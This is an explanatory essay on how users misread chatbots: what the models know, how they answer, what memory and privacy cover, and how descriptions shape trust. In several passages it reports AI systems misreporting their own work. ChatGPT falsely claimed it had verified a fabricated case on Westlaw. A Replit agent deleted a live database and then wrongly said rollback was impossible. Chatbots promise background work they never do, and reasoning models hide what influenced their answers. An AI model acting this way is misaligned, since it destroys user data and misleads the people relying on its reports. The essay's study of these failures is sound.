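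These users took each new instruction to mean that they had carried out the last one correctly. This is a good rule between people, since a teacher who sees a mistake doesn't normally go on to the next step. Users could also assume that the machine detected things it couldn't. One pair had closed the wrong cover, which sent the display back to an earlier instruction. They decided that the machine wanted them to reposition the document on the glass, although it had no sensor to detect the document's position.

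Suchman didn't count how often such things happened, and she chose tasks that had given new users trouble. The copier was also far more limited than a chatbot, which would probably clear up the confusion if someone typed "So it made four of the first?" But the user who asked that question glanced at the display and was satisfied, so she would have had no reason to type it. The same can happen when a chatbot talks someone through setting up a router. At step three, the user plugs the cable into the wrong socket and types "done". The chatbot has only that word to go on, so it gives step four, which the user takes as confirmation that the cable is in the right place.

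### Medical advice from incomplete accounts

People now bring chatbots problems where a missing fact can do more harm. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. In one of the paper's examples, a user types "I feel dizzy." Brief self-care advice may be enough if the user has skipped a meal and soon recovers, but weakness on one side of the body would make it an emergency. A doctor in the same room would have a good chance of noticing the weakness, but the user would have to tell a chatbot about it.

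An Oxford-led trial by Bean and colleagues (preprint 2025, later published in a journal) tested what happens when members of the public use language models to assess medical scenarios. The trial had 1,298 participants. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while participants using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

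The drop may occur because users leave out the decisive symptom, so that the model in effect answers a different case, or because the model mentions the right condition and users overlook it or settle on another. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users, but the two percentages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

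*Hx2Dx* (2026) isolates the effect of missing facts, because no user has to interpret the final answer. It compares how accurately recent models diagnose from a full case and from a conversation in which a model had to gather the facts. GLM 5.3 Flash gathered the facts best, and the other models all did better with its transcripts than with their own. Even with those transcripts, they scored 9.9 to 27.6 percentage points lower than on full cases. GPT Luna 6 had the widest gap, dropping from 83.9% to 56.3%. Facts that never come up in the conversation can therefore make the same model much less accurate.

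In July 2026 Hua and colleagues tested how newer models respond to a vague first message. They gave four invented cases to three models chosen to approximate what users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude get. One patient opens with a misspelled message about throwing up and perhaps having food poisoning. It emerges only later that he has diabetes, has skipped his insulin and is breathing strangely, which together suggest a life-threatening complication called ketoacidosis. All three models began with home care and a list of danger signs, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. Across the four cases, 9 of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

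Eight of the 12 first replies also asked at least three questions that bore on urgency, but a patient who has read three paragraphs about bland food may close the chat before reaching them. When a patient announced a dangerous plan, such as sleeping it off, the models corrected it in 8 of 9 cases. When Hua and colleagues added an instruction to ask first, none of the 12 first replies opened with self-care advice, though only one of the three models asked about illness or medicines at the start of the vomiting case. Each case ran once per model and condition, so the counts show that the pattern exists but are weak evidence of how common it is.

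The patient's account may also include someone else's opinion. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports on 960 replies from OpenAI's health service, launched in January 2026. When the written case included relatives or friends who played down the symptoms, the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases were 11.7 times as high, and most changes were towards less urgent care. Unlike a nurse, who can look at the patient and discount a relative's opinion, a chatbot has only the description that includes it.

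The same test found that the service sent 52% of emergencies to care that was not urgent enough, but this figure is a poor guide to ordinary conversations. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a partial replication with five leading models and 17 scenarios. Messages written the way patients write raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and the models handled ketoacidosis correctly every time. Forcing the models to choose one of four lettered options caused many of the failures in susceptible cases. The format casts less doubt on the effect of the relatives, because that effect comes from comparing cases within one format.

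### How often models check, and what they guess

When something is unclear, people interrupt each other with small questions, but language models have tended to answer without asking. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study of conversation logs in which humans were 15 times as likely as models to ask follow-up questions. That comparison is now old, and assistants have started to ask more questions.

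Chatbots readily produce signs of having understood. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) classes a phrase such as "I can help you write a story" as an acknowledgment, because it repeats part of the other person's request. Between people, such a phrase is decent evidence that the request was understood, but from a chatbot it shows only that the words were received. ELIZA could also repeat a user's words, without understanding them.

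A request is underspecified when it leaves out something the answer depends on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) measures how this affects deep research agents, which are programs that search many documents and write a report. For a large proportion of requests, removing or blurring a single key detail made the agents cover less of what the user needed. Leaving out the limits of the question, or replacing a technical term with a vaguer one, generally did more damage than leaving out a preference. But the citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so a user who carefully checked the sources could still miss that the report answered a slightly different question.

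Models often fill such gaps well, which makes the habit of leaving things out harder to break. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) describes an experiment with 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. Models often met requirements that the instructions didn't mention, but they did so inconsistently, and unstated requirements were more likely than stated ones to be met less well after the model changed. If a chatbot has always given a user recipes in grams, she may well think it knows she has no measuring cups, until an update leads it to give her a recipe in cups. Stating every requirement isn't a complete solution either, because performance fell when the instructions listed them all at once.

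Users who get a poor answer may blame their wording when the chatbot was missing a fact about their situation. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot to look up a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. The students frequently blamed themselves when it didn't return what they wanted, and thought a better-worded prompt would have worked. Better wording sometimes does help, but rewording a request for a restaurant won't help if the user hasn't mentioned that one of the guests uses a wheelchair.

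### What clarifying questions change

Developers are working on these problems, and the gap is arguably closing. Models can take in far more text at once than they could a few years ago, so a detail from early in a long conversation is less likely to get lost. Assistants ask more questions before they answer, and some keep information from earlier conversations.

Several studies support having chatbots ask users questions. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini. One version let users decide what to tell it. The other four interviewed them and were on average 27.57% more accurate when checked against diagnoses that participants had received from clinicians. It made no significant difference whether the interview followed the standard questions of medical training or the model chose its own. *A prospective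 randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) likewise found, among 802 US adults, that a chatbot with a structured procedure prepared people for medical appointments better than one with minimal instructions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports that, in a comparison with 130 participants, users preferred a chatbot that sought context to the model it was built from.

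But an assistant's questions also change how people read its answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions with firm requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. For half of the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. The researchers assembled the replies from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance. Each person saw three replies, two of which broke one requirement. A reply might recommend a lock that the user could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

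People who had answered questions felt more understood by the assistant than those who had not. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each reply, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted more of the correct replies unchanged (76% compared with 61%), but also more of the faulty ones (52% compared with 39%). Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown this difference.

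Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the replies that followed questions suited people's preferences better. That doesn't so easily explain a difference within the group that answered questions, where all the faulty replies respected the two preferences people had stated. People accepted 60% of these replies when the error was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They also named the error less often in the first case (23% against 37%). Once people had discussed the installation with the assistant, they seem to have considered all of it settled, even the deadline, which the question hadn't covered.

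Questions do more good than harm only if they prevent enough errors. At the acceptance rates in this experiment, people accept as many wrong answers as before if questions cut errors by a quarter (to 39/52 of their former number), and more if questions prevent fewer errors than that. The interviews in *SymptomAI* appear to have done better, since they were right about three-quarters of the time, an improvement that implies they removed well over a quarter of the errors. Two polite questions from a shop's chatbot might not prevent that many. The comparison is rough, because people may check medical advice more carefully than advice about locks.

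### What users may expect from memory

Memory saves people from repeating themselves. It generally works by storing notes or passages from earlier conversations and inserting some of them into the text that the model receives. A user who mentioned a stomach ulcer in March may therefore get suitable advice about fasting in June without mentioning it again. But the software may not have stored that fact or may not retrieve it, or the model may receive it and give the standard advice anyway, and the reply looks the same in each case.

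*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied complete ChatGPT histories donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The histories included 5,657 health conversations in which the user had revealed something relevant to their health in an earlier conversation. A model from another company rated the replies twice, first in isolation and then alongside everything the user had revealed before. About a quarter of the conversations that looked safe in isolation were rated high-risk for that user the second time. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points, because an ordinary training plan can be dangerous for someone with an old injury or an eating disorder.

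These ratings measure risk, and nobody checked whether anyone was harmed. The histories also go back to 2022, before ChatGPT had memory across conversations, so in many cases the model may never have received the earlier disclosure. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella nevertheless found high-risk cases in which the chatbot used information about the user to adjust its tone and content but added no warning. Such replies are especially misleading, because a user who sees her job and favourite sport mentioned has reason to think the reply also takes her ulcer into account.

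Memory can also attach a fact to the wrong person. Only 46% to 64% of the health conversations, depending on the country, were about the user's own health. A mother who asked about her son's asthma last month might later get advice about her own cough that assumes she has asthma.

The study looked at replies, so it can't show how many users believe that a chatbot remembers everything. But the belief would be harmful, because people who hold it stop mentioning things. Suppose the pregnant woman from the earlier example told a chatbot about her pregnancy a month ago. If the note reaches the model, the chatbot will warn her about an unsafe medicine as reliably as the pharmacist would, so when it gives no warning, the risk that the medicine is unsafe is about 1%. If there is only an even chance that the note reaches the model, and the chatbot never warns her without it, that risk is about 12%.

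## What users think the chatbot is doing when it answers

A user who stops mentioning her pregnancy because the chatbot "has a memory" is acting on a theory about how the program works. Most users have such a theory, though few could write it down. Their theory determines whether they think a reply is a stored record, a summary of web pages, a line from a script, a considered opinion or a likely sequence of words.

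### Looking up, following a script, thinking or predicting

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI system does when it responds to a question. Of these, 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database", 28% thought it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Mishra (2026) analysed the published data in *How do people think AI works?*

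Experience made almost no difference. Among regular users, 44% chose the database and 27% chose prediction. Regular users did better on a question about how AI systems learn to write, where the best answer was by reading huge amounts of text. But that answer fits either theory, because a person can know that a model was trained on huge amounts of text and still suppose that it looks up each answer in that text.

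The poll probably overstates how many people are wrong. None of the four answers mentioned searching the web, which many chatbots could already do, so someone who had seen ChatGPT list the pages it had opened might have picked the database as the nearest option. "Guessing" is also an unappealing description of a machine that is usually right. The 45% who chose the database therefore includes people thinking of a live search, which does sometimes happen, as well as people who wrongly believe that a language model contains a store of finished answers.

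Open questions bring out a wider range of ideas. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) collected 11,790 metaphors for how AI works from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. About 10% compared it to a tool, 10% to a brain, 9% to a search engine and 5% to a library or encyclopedia. Comparisons with search engines became rarer, while comparisons with assistants, teachers and friends became more common. One person described a computer predicting the next word, but prediction was not among the 20 main groups of metaphors. The researchers had told people not to worry about accuracy, and someone who compared AI to a librarian may not have believed that it looks up answers in a catalogue. Still, people who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more.

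Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 poll, about three in ten US adults thought first of chatbots when asked what technology AI brings to mind, and only 3% thought of search engines. People evidently see chatbots as a separate kind of product. But this doesn't show how they think chatbots work, since a person can name chatbots first and still believe they answer by searching.

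Interviews show more clearly how people use these theories. The students whom Seymour and colleagues watched using Copilot most often described it as something that turns a prompt into a web search and summarises the results. They were nearly right, because Copilot does feed results from Microsoft's Bing search engine to the model. They also had a good clue, since Copilot displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" before replying.

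But the students carried over other beliefs about search engines. They thought Copilot chose information by popularity, and some suspected that advertisers had paid for links. Many expected the same question to produce the same answer later if the sources hadn't changed, but a model's wording and sometimes its conclusion can vary between runs. They also took a link as proof that the linked page supported the sentence. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and got a link that looked like a health service page. It led to a course with "thyme" in its name, which taught how to talk to people in distress. The student noticed only when the interviewer asked what the website was about.

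Some users may think a chatbot follows its rules as if they were a script. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built chatbots by writing a purpose, a personality and a set of rules. They revised the rules more than anything else. Some of the 10- to 13-year-olds built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose, and one boasted that both of their bots were "pretty trustworthy", including the one designed to mislead, because they did what they were meant to do. A child who thinks of a rule as a line of program code would expect nearly every message to follow it. In the sample that the researchers graded with a language model, only 62% of messages kept to the rules well enough to pass, and only 45% served the stated purpose.

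People can still believe that a chatbot looks up its answers after being taught how it generates them. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 people without formal AI training after each had used one of two interactive tutorials on how language models produce text. The two groups answered 57% and 67% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. One question was about what a chatbot's model had done when the chatbot gave a correct answer without search or other lookup tools. The right choice was that the model had generated the answer from patterns and the answer happened to match a fact. The distinction between generating and retrieving was among the lower-scoring group's weakest points. Participants weren't tested beforehand, so the scores don't show how much they learned. A later section covers whether teaching changes behaviour.

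Users can know that chatbots make mistakes without understanding how those mistakes arise. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 mostly German and Swiss respondents, 82% of whom had heard of hallucinations, meaning fluent statements by a model that are false or have no source. Yet 49% of the users said that hallucinations had not changed their trust. Some of them may have been cautious from the start. But a user who believes that a chatbot looks up its answers can also mistake hallucinations for misfiled records. That user will check whether the chatbot retrieved the right record but won't think to check whether the record exists.

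### The same reply under two theories

Suppose a lawyer half remembers a colleague mentioning a court case, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the case is real. She asks a chatbot for cases on the same legal point, and it names this one. How sure she should now be depends on how likely the chatbot would be to name the case if it were real, compared with if it were not.

All the numbers here are invented. If the lawyer thinks the chatbot retrieves records, she might put the two rates at 99% and 1%, and Bayes' rule then gives

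0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99.

If the chatbot actually generates text, and would name the case 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not, the right figure is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

She believes there is a 1% chance that the case is invented, but the true chance is 25%. Nearly all of the gap comes from the chatbot naming invented cases 30% of the time. If it named real cases 99% of the time but still named invented ones 30% of the time, the chance that the case is real would rise only from 75% to 77%. A lawyer who tries the chatbot on a few famous cases and finds that it names them all has therefore tested only how often it names real cases, which matters less.

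Asking again helps less than it seems to. If she asks "Is that a real case?" and takes the yes as the result of a second lookup, her confidence rises from 99% to 99.99%. But the model's input for the second reply includes its first reply, which already presented the case as real. If the model would answer yes whether or not the case is real, the second reply gives her no new evidence, and the correct figure is still 75%.

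### *Mata v. Avianca* and the cases that followed

One lawyer has given a sworn account of making this mistake. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury on a flight to New York, and Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case because he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, who had practised law for some 30 years, researched the reply with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. The brief, filed in March 2023, cited several decisions that did not exist. When Avianca's lawyers couldn't find them, the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed what looked like extracts, which ChatGPT had also written.

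Schwartz testified that he had taken ChatGPT for "a super search engine". Castel's sanctions order of June 2023 quotes his reasoning when he couldn't find one of the cases: "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere." He thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, and it hadn't occurred to him that the program could make one up.

On his theory, this was not such a strange conclusion. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. Suppose that such a service misses 20% of real cases and, of course, all invented ones. A lawyer who was 99% sure before the failed search should still be 95% sure after it:

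0.99 × 0.2 / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.95.

A lawyer who was 75% confident that a case cited by a chatbot was real should have been only about 38% confident after failing to find it. But the lawyer misunderstood how the chatbot produced its answers, and so blamed the failed search on a gap in the database.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese*, was real. ChatGPT replied that it was. When he asked for the source, ChatGPT wrote that it had double-checked and that the case was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases it had no access to.

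Schwartz's testimony deserves some caution, because an honest misunderstanding would excuse him more than carelessness would. Judge Castel did not accept it as a complete explanation. He found that by the time the court demanded copies of the cases, Schwartz knew there was a high probability that two of them did not exist, and had avoided finding out. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total, and said the matter would have looked quite different if they had owned up promptly.

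The case got enormous publicity, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls hoping that it would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but similar cases kept appearing. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 116 cases in May 2025, by Willison's count, and about 712 by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The company Vaquill found 2,184 there on 12 October 2026, of which 1,492 were from the United States.

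The count covers only decisions in which a court dealt with such material, so it misses filings that nobody caught. It has also grown partly because more people use chatbots and more judges and opponents look for fakes. The count doesn't show how many of these people believed the chatbot was looking cases up. After three years of headlines, plenty of them must have known that chatbots invent cases and filed without checking anyway, perhaps because a deadline was close. In a sample of 114 cases involving lawyers, Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, found that the firms were overwhelmingly small or run by one person. Such firms often have little time and poor access to legal databases, and a better understanding of language models wouldn't fix either problem.

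Checking that a cited case exists is also not enough. Charlotin's entry for a British immigration case from November 2025 lists one fabricated decision and four real ones that the lawyer's filing misrepresented.

### Asking a chatbot about itself

When Schwartz asked the chatbot about *Varghese*, he also assumed that it could report on its own work. People ask a chatbot why it made a mistake, whether it really read a document, and what it can do. A human colleague can usually give a useful answer because she was there at the time. A chatbot responds by generating more text. It can draw on whatever is in the model's context, which may include a record of its tool calls and a list of its features, but the model has no general record of how it computed its earlier reply.

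In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit when the agent deleted a live database. He asked whether he could restore it, and the agent replied that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. The following month, the social network X briefly suspended the account of its own chatbot, Grok. When users asked why, Grok gave several contradictory explanations. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, wrote that Grok didn't know why it had been suspended.

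A chatbot's account of its own behaviour can depend on how the request is worded. Around New Year 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of children, one user asked it for a heartfelt apology and another for a defiant refusal to apologise, and it wrote both. Some news outlets reported the apology as if it were evidence of what had gone wrong and what would happen next.

In the children's workshops, a middle-school student found that a chatbot kept making things up and added a rule telling it to double-check all information. The student reported that this "helped a lot", citing the words "double check the information", which then appeared in the chatbot's displayed reasoning. Those words show that the model had processed the rule, but not that it checked anything. The improvement may have been real but had another cause. The workshop software secretly replaced replies with plausible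 errors when it judged a chatbot's instructions too vague, and the extra rule could have made the instructions specific enough to stop this.

Researchers can test such self-reports when they can find out by other means what the model did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding the units and carrying the 1. The model had not used this method, but its explanation matched how people write about addition.

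Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can also leave out what influenced their answers. In another Anthropic paper from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers slipped hints at the answer into questions. When a hint evidently changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39% of the time, so a reader would usually have been misled about why the model chose as it did.

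Self-reports are sometimes accurate, though. In a third Anthropic experiment from 2025, Jack Lindsey planted the internal pattern for a concept in a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings, and it almost never reported one when none had been planted. All of these models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may describe themselves better. But a user can't tell a good self-report from a bad one by reading it. There is often an easier test, as when Lemkin learned more by pressing the rollback button than by asking about it.

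It is unclear how often people ask a chatbot how it produced its answers or what will happen to their data. None of the 20 students in Seymour and colleagues' study asked Copilot either question.

### Promises to deliver later

A language model can easily write "I'll put the slides together and have them ready tomorrow morning," because colleagues often write sentences like this. In an ordinary chat, though, the model runs only while it is writing a reply. After that, nothing happens until the user sends another message, unless the surrounding software has started a separate job.

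Users on OpenAI's own forum have described waiting hours or days for files that ChatGPT had promised, and getting a new deadline each time they asked. There are no good figures on how common this is. OpenAI evidently knew about the problem, because the hidden instructions for ChatGPT that users extracted and published in 2025 state that the model cannot work in the background, and forbid it to tell people to wait or to estimate when it will finish.

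This error is hard for users to notice, because a program that is doing nothing is as silent overnight as a colleague who is working on the slides. The user gets no evidence of the error until the deadline, when it is too late. Asking "How is it coming along?" doesn't help much, since the chatbot is likely to reply with a progress report even though it has done no work.

Some chatbots do work in the background. OpenAI added scheduled tasks to ChatGPT in January 2025, research agents commonly run for many minutes, and coding agents can run for hours. So a chatbot's promise to have slides ready by tomorrow may be true in one chat window and false in another. A task that the software itself lists as running, ideally with a button to stop it, is better evidence of ongoing work than the chatbot's promise.

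### Assuming that the conversation is private

Users also have theories about where the information they give a chatbot goes. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), researchers asked 21 Americans to book a hotel through Google's Gemini and through ChatGPT, using invented personal details, and then to draw the path they thought the information took. The drawings fell into four types. With Gemini, four people thought the chatbot handled the booking itself with help from Google, four thought it simply passed their details to Google, and four made no distinction between the two. Others left Google out and showed the chatbot sending the details directly to the booking service.

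These pictures affected how safe people felt. Those who saw Gemini as a window onto Google, or as the same thing as Google, applied their opinion of the company to the chatbot. One woman worried about giving it a credit card number, but concluded that "generally, I trust Google." Seymour and colleagues saw no sign that the students' trust in Copilot came from their experience of Microsoft. The students were simply unconcerned, though they disliked the idea of a company using their data for advertising. They typed in a lot about themselves, and one did not realise that asking for halal restaurants reveals one's religion until the interviewer raised the subject. Both studies are small, and neither shows which attitude is more common.

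A company that guards its data well may still be legally required to hand it over. Conversations with a lawyer, doctor or therapist often have legal protection, but conversations with a chatbot do not gain that protection just because it gives similar advice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this publicly in July 2025 and warned that a court could require the company to produce users' most sensitive chats. At the time, a court order in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* already required OpenAI to keep many conversations that users had deleted.

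Bradley Heppner, a financier facing fraud charges, used Claude to prepare reports about his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that prosecutors could have the reports. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to pass data to the authorities, and that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. In the same month, a federal court in Michigan ruled that a woman who was representing herself could keep her exchanges with ChatGPT protected as preparation for her lawsuit. The law is therefore unsettled, but a user who assumes that conversations with a chatbot are as confidential as those with a lawyer is taking a serious risk.

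Meta's AI app launched in 2025 with a public feed, where people posted conversations about their health and legal troubles, in many cases apparently without realising that strangers could read them.

Users who wrongly believe a chatbot conversation is private may regret what they disclosed, even if every answer they received was correct. This harm differs from that of a false belief about accuracy because checking the answers afterwards can't undo the disclosure.

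### When the "wrong" theory is right

Some of these ideas are now at least partly true, so people need not drop them all and remember only that a chatbot predicts text. Products have changed faster than the warnings about them. A lawyer who took ChatGPT for a search engine in early 2023 was wrong, but today would often be right about at least part of what it does. Chatbots also run jobs in the background and keep notes from earlier conversations, and some business services have contracts that restrict what the provider may do with the data.

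The 28% who gave the approved answer in the Searchlight poll can therefore misjudge a chatbot too. Someone who knows only that the program predicts words may ignore a correct answer that the program has just retrieved from an official record, as Chloe does when the shop's lookup works.

A language model that can search is still not a search engine. A card in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, warns that the model's answer may not match the page it finds. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Those rates include answers that misstated the law or cited a real source that didn't support them, so they don't measure how often the tools invented cases. The tools are also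 older than today's, but a lawyer who trusted them as much as a perfect archive would have been far too confident.

The harder problem is to know which mode the chatbot is in, that is, whether it has searched, started a job or received a note from its memory on this occasion. Many products decide this for each message, and the text box looks the same either way. Suppose that the chatbot in the earlier example searches for half of its answers, with rates of 99% and 1%, and generates the other half unaided, with rates of 90% and 30%. A lawyer who can't tell which has happened should average them, to 94.5% and 15.5%. When the chatbot names her half-remembered case, she should be

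0.945 / (0.945 + 0.155) ≈ 0.86,

or about 86% sure. If she could see the mode, she would be 99% sure of some cases and 75% sure of others, and would know which ones to look up first.

The best evidence of what the chatbot did usually comes from the software around the model. The program that runs a search can display the query and the pages it opened, and it displays nothing if no search took place. The model can write "I've checked" whether or not it searched. Even a genuine search record proves only that a search ran. The pages may not support the reply even when the links are real, as the link about thyme was.

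In Ana's case, the shop's ordering system could fill in a box beside the chat with her order number, the purchase date and the last day for returns. She could then check the purchase date against her receipt, and she would have good reason to think the system had looked up her order.

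## Who users think is speaking: descriptions, labels, official settings and minds

An order record beside the chat would help Ana more than Ben, who takes "the refund applies" as an employee's promise. Ben needs to know whose words these are and whether anyone will honour them. Users mostly judge this from things outside the conversation, such as an advertisement, a label, the logo at the top of the page, or a persona with a name and a face.

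### One chatbot with three descriptions

Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, tested how a short introduction to a chatbot affects users' trust in it. They had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether to recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, they told one group that the chatbot cared about its users, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to manipulate them. Psychologists call this priming. About half the participants used a chatbot built on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and the rest used a version of ELIZA.

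Most people accepted the two more pleasant descriptions. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told that the chatbot cared believed it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives. The warning was much less convincing. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* reports that only 24% of people warned about the GPT-3 chatbot thought it was malicious. MIT News gives 44%, but the lower figure fits the data better. In the supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction*, the averages for GPT-3 users who saw the chatbot as manipulative are all consistent with a group of 16 people. About 50 people received the warning, so 44% would be 22.

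The descriptions changed how people rated the GPT-3 chatbot, but made no significant difference to these ratings of ELIZA.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3: gave effective advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
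| ELIZA: empathetic | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| ELIZA: gave effective advice | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

ELIZA's users strongly agreed that it often said things that made no sense. They rated it so low that a warning could hardly lower their ratings further, but a favorable description could have raised them and didn't. A description seems to have an effect only when the chatbot is good enough to fit it. If so, descriptions may matter more as chatbots improve.

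The gap looks even wider when users are grouped by the motives they came to believe the chatbot had. GPT-3 users who thought it cared rated its trustworthiness at 5.17, and those who thought it was manipulative rated it at 2.38. But Pataranutaporn and colleagues assigned the descriptions, not the beliefs, so someone who received useless advice may have decided afterwards that the chatbot was manipulative.

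MIT News also describes a feedback loop, in which people who think the chatbot cares write to it more warmly and get warmer replies. The supplement has stronger evidence for a negative loop than for this positive one. By both automatic measures of sentiment, users who suspected manipulation wrote more and more negatively to the GPT-3 chatbot, and its replies became more negative too. Users who thought it cared showed no significant trend in their own messages, and only one of the two measures showed a significant improvement in the replies they got. The evidence for the negative loop comes from only 16 people, and bad replies may have caused their suspicion as well as resulted from it.

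### Overselling and underselling newer models

GPT-3 is several generations old, and a description might influence people less when they know the product better. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* with six later models, the best of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each of the 162 participants first saw a page that named a model and showed scores for its abilities. For two-thirds of them, the page described a stronger or weaker model than the one they then used. Participants used the model they were given to recreate a picture, write to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

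Before they started, people whose model was oversold rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those whose model was undersold rated it at 4.79. After the three tasks, the gap was smaller but still there. The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually used. People's opinion of the model rose or fell with whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, not with how well they had done.

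The descriptions did affect how people worked. On the acronyms, the oversold group sent more and shorter messages, mostly commands, and the text they submitted was about twice as close to the model's own wording (a similarity of 0.32 versus 0.17, where 1 is a perfect copy). This could be a sign of reliance, though the acronyms weren't measurably worse. GPT-5 graded them, and it agreed with human judges only about as well as the judges agreed with each other, which wasn't very well, so the grading could have missed a small effect on quality.

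In an earlier experiment, reported in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), people rated a chatbot more highly when it had been described modestly. They planned a trip with a travel bot that was secretly a human typing the replies. The researchers described the bot as a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant", without telling the typists which. People expected less of the toddler and the teenager, but after using the bot they rated these two as more usable than the other two (4.02 out of 5 against 3.58) and were keener to go on using them (4.25 against 3.42).

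Assimilation theory predicts that praising a chatbot in advance will improve people's experience of it, because they bend their experience to fit what they expected. Contrast theory predicts the opposite, because people judge the difference between what they expected and what they got. Khadpe and colleagues found a contrast effect for competence but some assimilation for warmth, since people were more willing to cooperate with a bot described as warm. Morabito and colleagues found that an inflated first impression partly persisted.

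Both results can be true if people overlook small gaps between how a chatbot is described and how it performs but notice large ones. It is easy to see that a human who can compare hotels is far more capable than a toddler, but harder to see the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in a few acronyms. This explanation fits a follow-up experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, in which changing the description from "toddler" to "middle schooler" was enough to remove most of the benefit.

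Companies still have a reason to boast about their bots, because people are more willing to try one that sounds competent. When Khadpe and colleagues asked another 80 people which bots they would try, the competent-sounding ones averaged 2.95 out of 5 and the others 1.5. Such boasts matter most for overtrust when users can't easily see the product fall short. Travellers soon notice when a bot can't find a hotel, but someone who gets a wrong answer about a drug interaction may never find out.

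### Help that did not exist

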